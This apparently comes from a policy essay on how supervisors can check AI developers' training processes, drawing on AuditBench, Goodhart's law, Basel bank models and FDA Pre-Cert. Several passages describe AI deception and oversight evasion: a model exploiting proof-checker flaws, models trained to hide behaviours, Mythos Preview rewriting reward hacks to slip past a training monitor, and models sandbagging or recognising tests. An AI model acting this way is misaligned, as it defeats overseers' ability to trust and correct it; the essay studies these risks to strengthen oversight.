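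The examiner also has to trust the checker. Aaronson notes that bugs in Lean's kernel have let people prove that 0 = 1, and he thinks a sufficiently motivated AI could almost certainly exploit Lean's remaining flaws to prove something false. He sees no sign that this is happening, and is betting that the Riemann proof will stand. No AI result with a Lean certificate has needed a retraction, while several without one have. But the possibility of such an exploit matters more to a supervisor than to a mathematician, because a model under examination might have a motive to fool the checker.

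Other answers are easy to check because they are procedures that anyone can repeat. Several widely used cryptographic standards depend on seed numbers that the US National Security Agency supplied without explanation, and some people suspected that the agency had chosen them to hide a weakness. In *Claude reveals ECDSA curve origins* (October 2026), Anthropic announced that Claude had worked out where the seeds came from. Someone had initialized an ordinary random number generator with the clock time and tried its output, 20 bytes at a time, until a seed produced a valid curve.

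In *The NIST Elliptic Curves Seeds Bounty Has Been Claimed*, Valsorda (2026) describes writing his own version of the program to verify this. For the curve called P-256, the clock stood at 01:52:34 UTC on 16 August 1997, and the published seed was the 1,842nd that the generator produced. There are about 2^39 ways to choose one second in 1997 or 1998 and one of the first 8,000 seeds after it, but 2^160 possible seeds, so a false recipe with that much freedom would have less than one chance in 10^36 of producing a particular published seed by luck. A competent programmer could check the answer, even though people had failed for years to find it.

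This case also supports process evidence. More than 25 years of attempts to break the curves had not ended the suspicion, because testers could not rule out a weakness that only the agency knew about. Knowing the procedure did much more to reduce it. According to Valsorda, the agency would have had barely 30 bits of freedom in choosing a seed, or about a billion options, while the technique that worried critics relied on 70 bits. He concludes that 30 bits was too little to plant a backdoor, even though nobody can yet explain why about half of the valid seeds went unpublished. But one person could repeat this whole procedure, which is far from true of a frontier training run.

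Examiners can judge work beyond their own skill when the answer comes with a mechanical check or a procedure they can repeat.

### What a failure leaves open

Checks like these can prove that a model has an ability but not that it lacks one. In August 2026 Noam Brown of OpenAI said that the company had also tried other major problems without success and had not yet solved any of the Millennium Prize problems, among the most famous in mathematics (thezvi, *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*). Soon afterwards, mathematicians at OpenAI announced that 10,000 AI agents under their direction had resolved one of them, a question about the Navier-Stokes equations for fluid flow (Kakaes, *Transformation*). An outsider in August could not have known whether OpenAI's systems lacked the ability or just needed more computation and better organisation.

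The October release leaves similar doubts. Leech and colleagues report that OpenAI gave its model about 4,000 problems and counted 372 results, which took an average of about three hours of ordinary computing each. The failures on the other 3,600 or so suggest what the model could not do with roughly that much computing. To rule out a dangerous ability, a supervisor would need to know what the model could do with far more.

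Most safety claims are about what a model can't or won't do. One working attack shows that a model can write attacks, but showing that it can't requires ruling out every possible prompt. Mathematicians can prove statements about infinitely many numbers because numbers have exact definitions, but nobody has an exact definition of a harmful answer, or a way to prove that a model with billions of weights will never give one.

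For some dangers, it is hard to check even whether a model has succeeded. Testers can run an attack against a copy of the target software, but they can't safely make a pathogen to see whether a model's recipe works. Advice slightly biased towards a sponsor may look sound to anyone but an expert. Taylor writes that verification works in mathematics but lags behind in engineering, biotechnology and defence. He calls the widening gap between what AI can do and what people can check "verification asymmetry".

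The same limit applies to dispositions, since any number of honest days only puts a bound on how often a model commits sabotage.

### Training that few people read

A non-expert can understand the procedures if they amount to a checklist. Anyone can confirm that a company has a policy of reviewing its graders and that somebody signed the review. Judging whether the review was any good is much harder. Redwood Research thought that Anthropic's staff could have found the exposed chains of thought in a few hours, but only if they knew what to look for.

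A process reviewer also needs to know something about the technology under review. In 2018 a self-driving car hit and killed a woman crossing a dark street in Arizona. Coglianese and Crum suggest that an outside reviewer of the company's safety plan might have recommended more testing at night. The reviewer would have needed some understanding of how such cars fail to notice that the plan lacked this testing.

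The volume of material is growing too, and models now write much of it. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged as of May 2026, up from a low single-digit percentage before February 2025. It also reports that a typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. If reviewers had read all the code in 2024 and could read no faster now, they would read about an eighth of it.

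Individual engineers have gone further. Fortune (2026) quotes one at Anthropic who submitted 22 code changes one day and 27 the day before, all written entirely by Claude, and a pseudonymous OpenAI researcher who no longer writes any code. These figures cover all kinds of code, so they don't show how much of the code used to train models is written by AI, though it would be surprising if that code were an exception.

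HotHardware's *Claude Is Rapidly Building Its Own AI Successor* reports that some people at Anthropic already feel human review is becoming a bottleneck, and that a Claude reviewer now examines every proposed code change. This may well catch many errors, but it means that Anthropic's models both write most of the company's code and check it. An outside examiner who asks which person understood a particular change may therefore not get a satisfactory answer.

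Human review is often missing elsewhere. Amplifying's *Coding Agents Index* found that 54.5% of 268 changes written by AI agents for established public projects in July and August 2026 were merged without a human reviewer other than the author. Half of the Claude Code changes were merged within 20 minutes. This is only weak evidence about how frontier models are developed, because public projects may have looser review than AI companies, and an author may have read the code before submitting it.

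People still make some of the important choices. HotHardware reports that Claude remains much weaker at deciding which problems are worth solving than at carrying out a well-specified experiment. A log of what staff decided and why may therefore stay readable for longer than the code that carried out those decisions. Apollo Research's proposed process reviews would examine such a log.

Otherwise the argument for procedures begins to undermine itself. If examiners can't judge work beyond their skill, they also can't judge the growing share of training work that models do. Coglianese and Crum compare their approach to a leash, which protects people only while somebody keeps a firm grip on it. A defender could reply that the supervisor only needs to confirm that competent people inside the company are reading the code. But the supervisor would then depend on the company's judgement of its own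 work, and on the company having enough competent people to read the code.

Machines could check some procedural claims without anyone reading the code. For example, Redwood proposes changing only the chain of thought and seeing whether the reward changes. A supervisor could require this test and understand the result without knowing how the grader works, but an expert would still have to think of the test.

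### Too few people to do the checking

Examining a training process therefore requires experts, and governments have struggled to put them where they are needed. Taylor, who established the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, thinks its early design should have placed evaluators inside and alongside the companies, but the team was small and lacked the funding and access to do that. In August 2026 he wrote that the problem remained. He compares current evaluation to testing a computer chip at the end of the production line, which shows that the chip failed but not which step went wrong. Chip makers measure at every step so that they can still act on what they find.

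His comparison supports collecting process evidence, but it also shows how much measurement that would require. Brundage and colleagues want the number of auditing organisations to grow rapidly without a loss of quality, and suggest that auditors who lack some of the expertise they need form consortia or hire subcontractors. They also warn that auditing could become a checkbox exercise, which seems most likely where auditors don't understand what they are reading. The teams now working inside the companies are tiny for the task. METR has six people at Anthropic, and Apollo Research has six at OpenAI for four months.

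More staff would not be enough without the power to demand information. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) notes that regulators cannot independently find out what systems a company uses internally, what those systems can do or how its employees use them. The paper describes this problem as circular, because regulators need the information to oversee the systems but cannot force the company to provide it unless they already have oversight.

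### Examiners with AI assistants

AI could make up for some of the missing expertise. In the weeks after OpenAI's October release, Moshkovitz studied the Unique Games proof with several other specialists and with GPT-6 Astra, one of OpenAI's models. By November she understood it well enough to give a three-hour public lecture on its main ideas, as Aaronson recounts in *More podcasts, conversations, talks* (2026). GPT-6 Astra came from the same company as the proof, but this did little harm because anyone could check the proof in Lean. A misleading explanation might have wasted her time, but it would not have made the theorem false. An examiner who relies on AI to interpret a training run has no comparable independent check on the result.

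*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) measured how well an AI investigator could identify hidden behaviours in other models. The investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, examined 56 versions of the open model Llama 3.3 70B, each trained to have a hidden behaviour and to avoid admitting it. The investigator made ten guesses at the end of each attempt, and the attempt counted as a success if another model judged any of them right.

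| What the investigator could use | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Ordinary conversation | 35.5% |
| Conversation, plus a helper model that wrote many varied texts for the target to continue | 58.0% |
| Conversation, plus a tool that pushed the target's internal activity towards honesty | 22.3% |

The honesty tool hurt the investigation because it often made targets confess to faults they didn't have, and the investigator followed these false leads. Some targets were also much harder to investigate than others. The hardest had learned their behaviour from example conversations, and further training had then penalised them for confessing. Across all the tools, the investigator succeeded against these targets only 22.2% of the time.

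The formula from the first section shows how much reassurance such an audit could offer. Suppose that 10% of models are dangerous, that the audit finds their faults at the rates Sheshadri and colleagues measured, and that it never flags a safe model. If the audit finds nothing, the chance that a model is dangerous falls to 6.7% with ordinary conversation and 4.5% with the best tool. For models as difficult to audit as the hardest group, it falls only to 8.0%. These are best cases, because any false positives would mean fewer safe models pass, which would raise all three percentages. *AuditBench* can't show how common false positives are, since every model it tests has a hidden fault.

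AI audits are easy to repeat, which helps with some targets. One target model was sceptical of AI regulation, and the investigator discovered this through conversation in 1 of 16 attempts. At that rate, 11 attempts would give about an even chance of discovering its scepticism, but they would also leave the examiner with 110 guesses to sort through.

Llama 3.3 70B was also far from the frontier by the time of the experiment, so the results are limited evidence of how a weak investigator would fare against a much stronger target. One proposal for that situation is debate, in which two strong models argue opposite sides in front of a weaker judge, in the hope that each will expose the other's errors. This should work best when a dispute comes down to a single step that the judge can check alone, as in a formal proof. A dispute over whether a grader gradually taught a model to deceive people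 may not come down to such a step. A capable opponent can also mislead the judge, as Mythos Preview did when it rewrote reward hacks to get them past Anthropic's training monitor.

An examiner also has to ask whether the assistant is really trying. *ANCHOR* (2026) reports that existing AI auditors either refuse to play a malicious user or play one but fail to get the model to do harmful work, which makes models look safer than they are. A deceptive assistant could make a model look safer on purpose by not reporting what it found.

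Examiners can get around part of this problem by letting an untrusted assistant search the records and trusting only the findings they can confirm themselves. Sheshadri and colleagues found that checking a suspicion against the evidence was easy, while coming up with the right suspicion was hard. If the assistant reports a prompt that makes the model sabotage its user's work, anyone with access to the model can run the prompt. But if it reports finding nothing, examiners must rely entirely on its skill and honesty. Supervisors can estimate how often the assistant misses things by planting known faults for it to find, as Sheshadri and colleagues did, provided that it doesn't recognise the exercise and try harder than usual.

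### Facts that anyone can check

However capable models become, an auditor who isn't an AI expert will still be able to check some facts about a company's procedures. These include whether the company ran a required test before release, whether it tested the same file that it released, who could override a bad result, and how long staff took to act on a warning. The evidence is dates, signatures, file hashes and messages. A company can falsify these, but the auditor doesn't need to understand the model to read them.

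According to Taylor, for example, Hugging Face had found and stopped the attack on it five days before OpenAI realised that one of its own tests was responsible. Anyone can see from those dates that the victim noticed first, which is a serious finding about OpenAI's monitoring. But it is much weaker evidence of whether OpenAI's next model will attack anyone. Facts of this kind mostly show how much damage a dangerous model could do before somebody stops it.

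A non-expert can also easily find out who could override a warning, but interpreting the answer is harder. Apollo Research declined to give a formal assessment of Claude Opus 4.6, and Anthropic released the model soon afterwards. A non-expert can confirm both facts and ask who approved the release. They would need expertise to judge whether Anthropic's other evidence justified it.

A supervisor who finds a skipped test or an ignored warning has a strong reason to look further, but finding neither is only weak reassurance. The system that broke into Hugging Face did so during a test of its hacking abilities, so an inspector who asked only whether OpenAI had run such a test would have recorded a pass.

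## What happens when approved procedures become targets

The facts that are easiest for an auditor to check are often the easiest for a company to arrange. Suppose a supervisor notices that companies that keep a detailed training log tend to build safer models, and makes the log a condition of release. Every company will then keep one, including the careless ones, so the log will no longer show which companies are careful.

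Writing about British monetary policy in 1975, the economist Charles Goodhart observed that statistical regularities tend to break down once people rely on them for control. Goodhart's law now usually means that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. How badly the measure fails depends on the mechanism behind the failure.

### Four ways for a measure to fail

Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, describe four mechanisms, and each could affect an approved training procedure.

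Regressional Goodhart comes from random error in a measure. Suppose a supervisor scores how well each company followed the procedure, and the score equals the model's true safety plus random noise. A company with a very high score probably has a safer model than most, but it has probably also been lucky. If safety and noise both follow a bell curve and vary equally, companies that score 20 points above average will have models that are, on average, only 10 points safer than average. Every imperfect measure has this problem. *Embedded Agency* (2019) describes it as the easiest form of Goodhart to deal with, because a supervisor who knows how noisy the score is can correct for it.

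In extremal Goodhart, pressure on a measure pushes it outside the range where anyone has checked that it tracks the goal. For example, companies might have reviewed between 5% and 20% of their training environments, with those that reviewed more having fewer faulty ones. If a supervisor then requires 100%, a company with the same number of reviewers can comply only by spending a fraction of the time on each environment, and the old relationship between reviews and faults may disappear. This is harder to foresee than random error because the earlier data would not have shown it.

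Causal Goodhart occurs when someone changes a measure without changing what made it informative. If careful management leads to both good logs and safe models, ordering a careless company to keep a log doesn't make its management careful. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives a similar example from AI training. Informative answers may be both longer and better, so a program that scores answers may learn to reward length. Training a model to raise its score then produces longer answers that are no better.

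Adversarial Goodhart requires someone whose goals differ from the supervisor's. A company that has to attest to its final training run could do the questionable training on an earlier, undeclared model, such as Teacher in the hypothetical case above. Rewards can also create the problem they are meant to solve. Manheim and Garrabrant mention the story, possibly a legend, that British authorities in India paid for dead cobras, which led people to breed cobras. If a supervisor gave companies credit for every faulty grader they repaired, companies might produce more faulty graders.

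Stricter standards can make matters worse. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) distinguishes a weak form of the law, in which pushing a measure further is useless, from a strong form, in which it does harm. The paper proves that the outcome depends on how often very large gaps occur between the measure and the goal. Forged records could plausibly cause such gaps. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 5 of 100 companies forge everything, and that only 2% of honest companies have a spotless record because something goes wrong in nearly every training run. A supervisor who insists on spotless records will approve the five forgers and about two honest companies, so a record with a few admitted mistakes would be much more reassuring than a spotless one.

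### When paperwork and safety compete

A company can neglect safety in favour of paperwork without forging anything. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) studies workers with several tasks, only some of which their employer can measure. Its main example is the proposal to pay teachers according to pupils' test scores. Critics feared that teachers would drill basic skills and spend less time on curiosity and creative thinking, which the tests didn't measure.

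For an AI developer, let d be the effort that goes into documented steps and s the effort that goes into making the model safe in ways no outsider can measure. A simplified version of their model gives the developer this net benefit:

w × d + m × s − ½(d² + s² + 2k × d × s)

Here w is the reward for documented steps, such as faster approval. The developer's own motive for safety is m, which might come from conscience or from fear of an accident. The last part is the cost of the effort, and k represents how far the two tasks compete for the same people and time. As long as it does some of each, the developer does best by choosing

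d = (w − km) / (1 − k²)

s = (m − kw) / (1 − k²)

If k is positive, raising w reduces s. The following invented figures use m = 10 and k = 0.5.

| Reward for documented steps (w) | Effort on documented steps (d) | Effort on unmeasured safety (s) |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 | 10 |
| 8 | 4 | 8 |
| 11 | 8 | 6 |
| 14 | 12 | 4 |

A supervisor who could see only the middle column would think that the policy was working very well.

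The effect reverses if documentation makes safety work easier. With k = −0.5, raising the reward from 5 to 14 increases s from about 17 to about 23. So the effect depends largely on which documents the supervisor asks for. Engineers need a record of what they changed during training to find their own mistakes. A signed statement that the company has a review policy probably doesn't help anyone build a safer model. Nobody seems to have measured k for any of these documents.

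Holmstrom and Milgrom also considered the extreme case in which a worker doesn't care how their effort is split between two tasks. Any reward for the measured task then draws all the effort away from the other one. If the unmeasured task is essential, the employer does best to pay a fixed wage, no matter how accurately it can measure the other task. They suggest that this is why home renovation contracts rarely include a bonus for finishing on time. Such a bonus would be easy to write into the contract, but the builder might earn it by taking less care over details.

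### Repairs that select for a clean appearance

Developers can run into Goodhart's law during training even without a supervisor. Apollo Research argues that a series of individually reasonable fixes to a model's bad behaviour can become an optimisation process. Staff continue until they see nothing wrong, so the process favours fixes that hide problems as well as fixes that remove them.

Apollo is most concerned about evidence that developers supposedly never train against, such as the chain of thought. Suppose staff notice alarming reasoning and train the model on examples of nicer-looking reasoning. If they do this often enough, the result is hard to distinguish from penalising the alarming reasoning directly. This can happen without a technical error like those that exposed the reasoning to graders at Anthropic and OpenAI, because staff read the reasoning themselves and adjust the training.

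A hypothetical example shows how the problems could build up. A model starts with 100 visible faults, and each round of repairs removes 30% of the faults still visible and hides another 10%.

| Rounds of repairs | Still visible | Removed | Hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 60 | 30 | 10 |
| 2 | 36 | 48 | 16 |
| 5 | 8 | 69 | 23 |
| 10 | 1 | 75 | 25 |

After ten rounds, the model looks almost perfect but has about 25 hidden faults. A model that started with only four visible faults would end up looking just as clean, with one hidden fault. Someone who tested only the finished models might not be able to tell them apart, but someone who also read the repair logs would see that one had needed far more patching. The logs are therefore process evidence in their own right, in addition to the training data they refer to. They would also record how staff made the repairs, which matters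 because fixing a grader and going back to an earlier checkpoint presumably hides fewer faults than training the behaviour away.

The example assumes that a quarter of the repairs only hide the fault. Nobody has measured that share for real training, so nobody can say how many repairs are too many. Apollo would like developers to report an overall measure of the pressure their repairs have put on a model, but it expects no scientific consensus on such a measure until developers begin to disclose the information. It also points out that developers have an obvious incentive to understate the pressure. If a supervisor limited the number of logged repairs, a company could combine several repairs into one entry, or abandon a troubled run and start again with a new log.

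### German banks and their approved models

The best measurements of what happens to an approved procedure come from banking. Banks must fund part of their lending with capital, which is shareholders' money that can absorb losses. Under the Basel II rules, which Germany introduced in 2007, a bank could use its own models to estimate each borrower's probability of defaulting within a year, and lower estimates reduced the capital it needed. Supervisors had to approve the models, and a bank had to show that it had already used a model internally for at least three years. The nearest equivalent in AI would be a supervisor who approved a company's method of assessing risk and then relied on the results.

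Behn, Haselmann and Vig (2021), in *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation*, checked the estimates against what borrowers did between 2008 and 2012, using the German central bank's register of loans of at least €1.5 million. Of the 1,603 banks in their sample, 45 adopted the new approach, mostly the largest. Supervisors approved the models one portfolio at a time, which created a natural experiment. Within the same bank, the reported estimates determined how much capital the bank needed for some loans but had no effect on its capital for loans whose models were still waiting for approval.

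| | Estimate determined the capital | Estimate had no effect on capital |
|---|---|---|
| Average predicted default rate | 1.76% | 2.62% |
| Actual default rate | 2.59% | 2.17% |
| Average interest rate charged | 8.8% | 7.9% |

On average, the banks underestimated the risk only where a low estimate saved them capital. The recession doesn't explain this, because the gap between the two groups persisted in every year of the study, including during the recovery. Differences between the borrowers don't explain it either, because when two banks lent to the same firm in the same year, the estimate was 22% to 29% lower if it counted towards capital.

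The errors were also largest for the borrowers that looked safest, where a small reduction in an estimate saves the most capital under the Basel formula. Among the quarter of loans with the lowest estimates, the average predicted default rate was 0.06%, but 0.53% defaulted. Banks with less capital to spare also gave lower estimates for the same firm. Behn and colleagues calculated that using actual default rates would have raised the capital required for the unsecured part of these loans by €34.7 billion, or 76%.

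The approved models were slightly better than the unapproved ones at distinguishing firms that would default from firms that wouldn't. So the supervisors may well have approved the right models and still received misleading numbers from them.

The bias came mainly from new loans. In 2009, the banks underestimated risk by about 0.8 percentage points more for loans issued in the year after the reform than for loans issued the year before. Behn and colleagues found no significant change in the estimates for existing borrowers when a portfolio moved to the new system. Supervisors would have noticed such a change. The paper does not accuse the banks of fraud. Loan officers may have left out unfavourable information that was hard to verify, such as doubts about a firm's management. Some of the bias could have been unintentional, because the bank whose model was most optimistic about a firm was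 the most likely to win its business. But the banks charged more interest on the loans they had reported as safer, which suggests they knew about the risk.

The supervisors had to check hundreds of models one at a time, and a single model covers too few defaults to reveal a bias quickly. They also couldn't see the interest rates. Behn and colleagues found the pattern by counting defaults across all the banks. A supervisor of AI companies would have nothing similar to count, because there are only a few frontier companies and the worst outcomes might happen once or not at all, so an equally large bias could go undetected.

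### Certificates that buyers do not check

Companies that buy business software commonly ask the seller for a SOC 2 report, in which an independent auditor reviews the seller's security controls. According to Corporate Compliance Insights, a trade publication, buyers tend to relax and look no further once they have the report. In March 2026, a group of anonymous former customers accused Delve, a startup that helps companies obtain these reports, of misconduct, alleging that the certifications of hundreds of its clients had been fabricated. They cited a leaked internal spreadsheet.

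Delve denies this. In a statement that Infinity Compliance reproduces, it attributes the claims to a targeted cyberattack and a misrepresentation of internal data. It also says it has never signed an audit report, and that independent auditors review the evidence and issue the final certifications. The allegations remain unproven, so they are not evidence of how common false certificates are. But a buyer who had only the report could not have settled the dispute. The accusers relied on an internal file that buyers do not normally see.

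### Tests are gamed as well

Volkswagen showed that a company can also cheat on a test of the finished product. Its diesel cars contained software that recognised the official emissions test from signals such as the position of the steering wheel, and turned on the full emission controls only then. The cars passed the laboratory test, but some emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides on the road.

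AI companies can improve a test result without any such device. Chatbot Arena ranks models by asking people to compare their answers. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh et al., 2025) reported that Meta privately tried 27 versions of its models there before releasing Llama 4, though the site's operators disputed parts of the study. Trying many versions privately and publishing only the best result helps a company even if all the versions are equally good. If 27 equally good versions each had a score with a random error whose standard deviation was 10 points, the highest score would on average be about 20 points too high. This is regressional Goodhart again, and it doesn't require the company to lie.

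| | Records of how a company made the model | Tests of the finished model |
|---|---|---|
| What a company can do | Omit a run, choose which parts to show, or sign off work that staff barely did | Train on similar tasks, submit the best of many versions, or supply a different model |
| What a deceptive model can do | Produce innocent-looking training data | Recognise the test and behave well, or underperform |
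| Who might notice | Employees, inspectors with access, or researchers who can count later harm | Anyone who can use the product and compare it with the test results |

A company can probably game records more easily than tests, because it writes the records and outsiders rarely see the work behind them. Tests are probably easier for a deceptive model to game, since it can adjust its behavior during a test but usually has no control over the company's logs.

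Outsiders can also expose a gamed test more easily than a gamed record. Researchers at West Virginia University found Volkswagen's high diesel emissions by driving cars on ordinary roads with portable measuring equipment, without needing the company's files. Outsiders may have nothing to compare a gamed record with until someone leaks a document or enough harm has occurred to count. But even a gamed test can go unexposed for years. Volkswagen had been selling the cars in the United States since the 2009 model year, and regulators did not make the cheating public until 2015. If an AI model misbehaves only once in a million requests, ordinary users are unlikely to notice that its behavior differs from its test results.

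### Making cheating less worthwhile

Manheim (2020) acknowledges in *Building Less Flawed Metrics* that some distortion is unavoidable, so a remedy can only reduce the damage. Random inspection does this with little effort when the problem is selective presentation. Suppose a company has 1,000 graders and has properly reviewed only 100 of them. If the company chooses which ten an inspector examines, it can pick all ten from those 100. If the inspector chooses ten at random, the chance that all ten were properly reviewed is about one in 15 billion. The inspector still needs a complete list of the graders and enough expertise to recognise a bad review.

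Surprise inspections are less useful for checking digital records than for checking a factory, since staff may be able to alter a file in the time it takes an inspector to reach the building. Companies could make such changes detectable by committing to cryptographic fingerprints of their records as they create them. An unannounced visit is more useful for interviewing staff before they can prepare, and for seeing whether they know the procedures they have supposedly been following.

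Keeping tests secret makes it harder for a company to train for them. But if the company runs the model on its own servers, it can read the questions afterwards, so each test may stay secret only until its first use. A model may also recognise that it is being tested, even if the test is unfamiliar. Supervisors could instead look at information that companies produce for their own use and have no reason to distort. The interest rates would have been such a check on the German banks. A supervisor of AI companies might look at which tasks a company lets its own model do without review. If a company tells the public that a model is trustworthy but doesn't let the model change the company's code unsupervised, the supervisor should ask why. This would work less well once companies knew that supervisors were looking.

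Supervisors could also compare past attestations with later incidents, much as Behn and colleagues compared estimates with defaults. This would show whether models with clean records had fewer incidents, but it would require many models. Suppose that 10% of models with clean records and 20% of the others later have a serious incident. Detecting that difference reliably would take about 200 models in each group, far more than the frontier companies release in a year. Counting minor incidents, which are more common, would produce a result sooner, but it would also give companies a reason to report fewer of them.

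Making companies liable for harm avoids the need to measure their effort. It corresponds to Holmstrom and Milgrom's case of a worker who owns the asset they use, and so loses money if it deteriorates. They find that this arrangement works best when the asset's value doesn't vary much by chance and the owner can tolerate risk. Catastrophic harm from AI is close to the opposite case, because it would be rare and might cost far more than the company could pay. Liability is therefore more promising for frequent, moderate harms, such as faulty code or leaked data.

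Penalties for breaking written promises are a poor replacement. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the published safety policies of twelve AI companies against 65 criteria, drawn largely from other high-risk industries. The scores ranged from 8% to 34%, with a median of 18%. Many policies relied on phrases such as "may consider", and some commitments had become weaker without a clear explanation. California's SB 53 allows fines of up to $1 million when a company violates its own policy, so the cheapest way to avoid a fine may be to promise less. Publishing the scores gives companies a reason to promise more, but it rewards better wording. Stelling and colleagues calculate that a company could reach 54% by adopting the best commitments its competitors have already published. They caution that they scored whether commitments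 were present, not their quality, and that companies may not do what their documents describe.

A supervisor can also limit how much a company gains from a good record. The later Basel III rules set a minimum for the default estimates that banks may use, and limit how far a bank's own models can reduce its capital below the standard requirement. A bank that manipulates its estimates can still lower its capital, but only to that limit. Under a similar rule for AI, a good training record could shorten a model's testing but never replace it.

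## What happened in other fields that certified the process

Regulators outside AI have spent decades working out how far to trust a product because it was made by a good process. They relied on certifying the process where testing the finished product was slow, expensive or impossible. The results ranged from an excellent safety record to an abandoned pilot program.

### Models that banks use

A bank's predictions of loan losses take years to check, and few borrowers default in any one year, so supervisors can't wait for the results before they let the bank use a model. In 2011 the Federal Reserve and another US bank regulator therefore issued guidance, known as SR 11-7, that asked banks to review a model's design and the evidence gathered while developing it, and also to monitor the model in use and compare its predictions with what happened. The reviewers had to be independent enough to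 criticise the model and have enough influence to get it changed.

Each check makes up for a weakness in the others. Accurate predictions during a calm period may be luck, and a review of the design might reveal that the model would fail in a recession. A well-designed model can become inaccurate when the bank starts lending to different customers, which monitoring should detect.

Three agencies replaced the guidance in April 2026. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) keeps all three checks but is meant mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets. Supervisors will not criticise a bank just for not following it, though they can still act if poor model management leads to unsafe practices or breaks the law. The guidance excludes generative and agentic AI as "novel and rapidly evolving" and lets banks choose their own controls for these systems.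 The agencies plan to ask for information about such models, according to KPMG (2026). So the supervisors with perhaps the most practice at combining the two kinds of evidence have not yet extended their method to language models.

The revised guidance does address one problem that AI supervisors share. A bank that buys a model may never receive its code, data or methodology, because the seller keeps them secret. The guidance still recommends that the bank learn how the seller designed the model and what data went into it, then track its performance. Tracking performance is much easier for a lender, which can count defaults, than for an AI supervisor.

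### What bank examiners should look at

Examiners also judge how a bank is run, and American regulators disagree about how much that should matter. In November 2025 the Federal Reserve published principles telling its examiners to focus on material financial risks. The law firm Orrick (2026) reports that an April 2026 update still steered them away from "processes, procedures, and documentation" that pose no such risk. The Federal Reserve updated the principles again in September 2026.

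According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Federal Reserve Board Clarifies and Amplifies Supervisory Operating Principles*, the April version allowed examiners to issue a formal finding that a bank was unsafe only if they had evidence that significant harm to its finances had already occurred or had a significant probability of occurring. An enforcement action on the same grounds required an "abnormal probability of abnormal harm". If a bank found a problem itself and promptly began to fix it, examiners would normally record only an observation. Examiners were also generally expected to accept the word of a bank's internal auditors that a problem was fixed, if they rated the auditors' work satisfactory.

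When the Federal Reserve (2025) released the principles, Michelle Bowman, its vice chair for supervision, said they sharpened supervision without narrowing it. Patomak's *Vice Chair Bowman Elaborates on Supervisory Priorities and Examination Approach* quotes a later speech in which she said examiners should look for risks that could weaken a bank's finances or make it fail. Otherwise, paperwork could take up too much of their attention.

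Michael Barr, her predecessor and still a Federal Reserve governor, made the opposing case on the day the principles came out. In *The Case for Strong, Effective Banking Supervision*, Barr (2025) argued that before bad management leads to a shortage of capital or cash, it usually shows up in inconsistent procedures, unclear responsibilities and warnings that never reach senior staff. He was criticising a similar standard that two other agencies had proposed, and feared that the Federal Reserve would do the same or go further. Under the agencies' proposal, a bank with very poor controls against money laundering might escape a formal finding until it broke the law or examiners could show that financial harm had happened or was likely.

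Barr also objected to letting a bank's own auditors confirm that it had fixed its problems. The regulator of the mortgage companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac had tried this, and its inspector general warned in 2018 that the practice could impair the regulator's assessments.

Bank supervision offers some evidence that process matters. A 2021 working paper from a banking agency found that examiners' ratings of a bank's management helped to predict its later risk and performance. But each rating is the judgement of an experienced examiner who has seen the bank's finances as well as its procedures, so the finding doesn't show that a checklist of documents would predict anything.

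Both sides can cite the failure of Silicon Valley Bank in March 2023. The bank had put much of its depositors' money into long-term bonds, which lost value when interest rates rose. By the end of 2022, its unrealised losses on the bonds it planned to hold to maturity were about $15 billion, nearly as much as its equity of about $16 billion. Both figures were in its published accounts. When depositors noticed, they withdrew more than $40 billion in a day.

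The Federal Reserve's review, which Barr led, found that the bank had 31 open supervisory findings when it failed, about three times as many as similar banks, many of them about governance and controls. Examiners had noticed weaknesses in how the bank handled interest-rate risk in 2020, 2021 and 2022, but issued no formal finding about them until late in 2022. This fits Bowman's complaint, since examiners had a long list of concerns but acted too late on the most important one.

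The review also supports Barr. The bank had repeatedly exceeded its own limits on interest-rate risk since 2017, and in 2022 it responded by changing a model assumption so that the measured risk fell. An examiner who asked how the bank handled breached limits would have learned a lot about its management well before the losses appeared. The review found that a policy of reducing the burden on banks had led examiners to gather more evidence before acting. A higher standard of proof would presumably delay them further.

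An AI supervisor could not simply adopt Bowman's approach. Bank examiners can compare a bank's capital with a possible loss, and the Federal Reserve has been developing tests that make this comparison. Nobody can put a comparable number on the harm a model might do, so a supervisor who had to demonstrate material risk before acting would depend on capability and alignment tests, with all their weaknesses. Barr's warning about internal auditors applies more directly to AI. AI companies employ most of the people who understand their training runs, and a supervisor short of experts will be tempted to let those people certify their own fixes.

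### Software makers that regulators trust

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) came closest to replacing product review with approval of the developer, for software that counts as a medical device, such as programs that help diagnose a disease. The FDA reviewed these programs individually, but developers update software far more often than the 1976 law on medical devices was designed for.

The FDA's Pre-Cert pilot began in 2017. Companies would undergo an "excellence appraisal" of whether they had a strong culture of quality and could reliably develop safe software. Those that passed would get a shorter review of each product and would then monitor how it performed in use. *The Software Precertification (Pre-Cert) Pilot Program* (FDA, 2022) explains that the agency planned to test this by preparing mock applications under the new system and comparing them with ordinary reviews of the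 same products. Every real product still went through the ordinary review.

Only nine companies took part in the FDA's pilot, because under US law an agency needs approval from the White House budget office before it demands the same information from ten or more people or companies. The FDA also had to restrict the pilot to one legal route, for new kinds of device with no equivalent on the market, so few products qualified. Even for those products, any special rules the FDA set would have applied to later equivalent devices from companies it had never appraised. The agency could not make the nine companies hand over anything the law did not already require. They volunteered a lot of information, but in forms that were hard to compare.

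In September 2022 the FDA ended the pilot and concluded that the scheme was not practical without new legislation. RAPS, a professional society for regulatory affairs, reports that at least one expert had warned early on that the agency lacked the legal authority.

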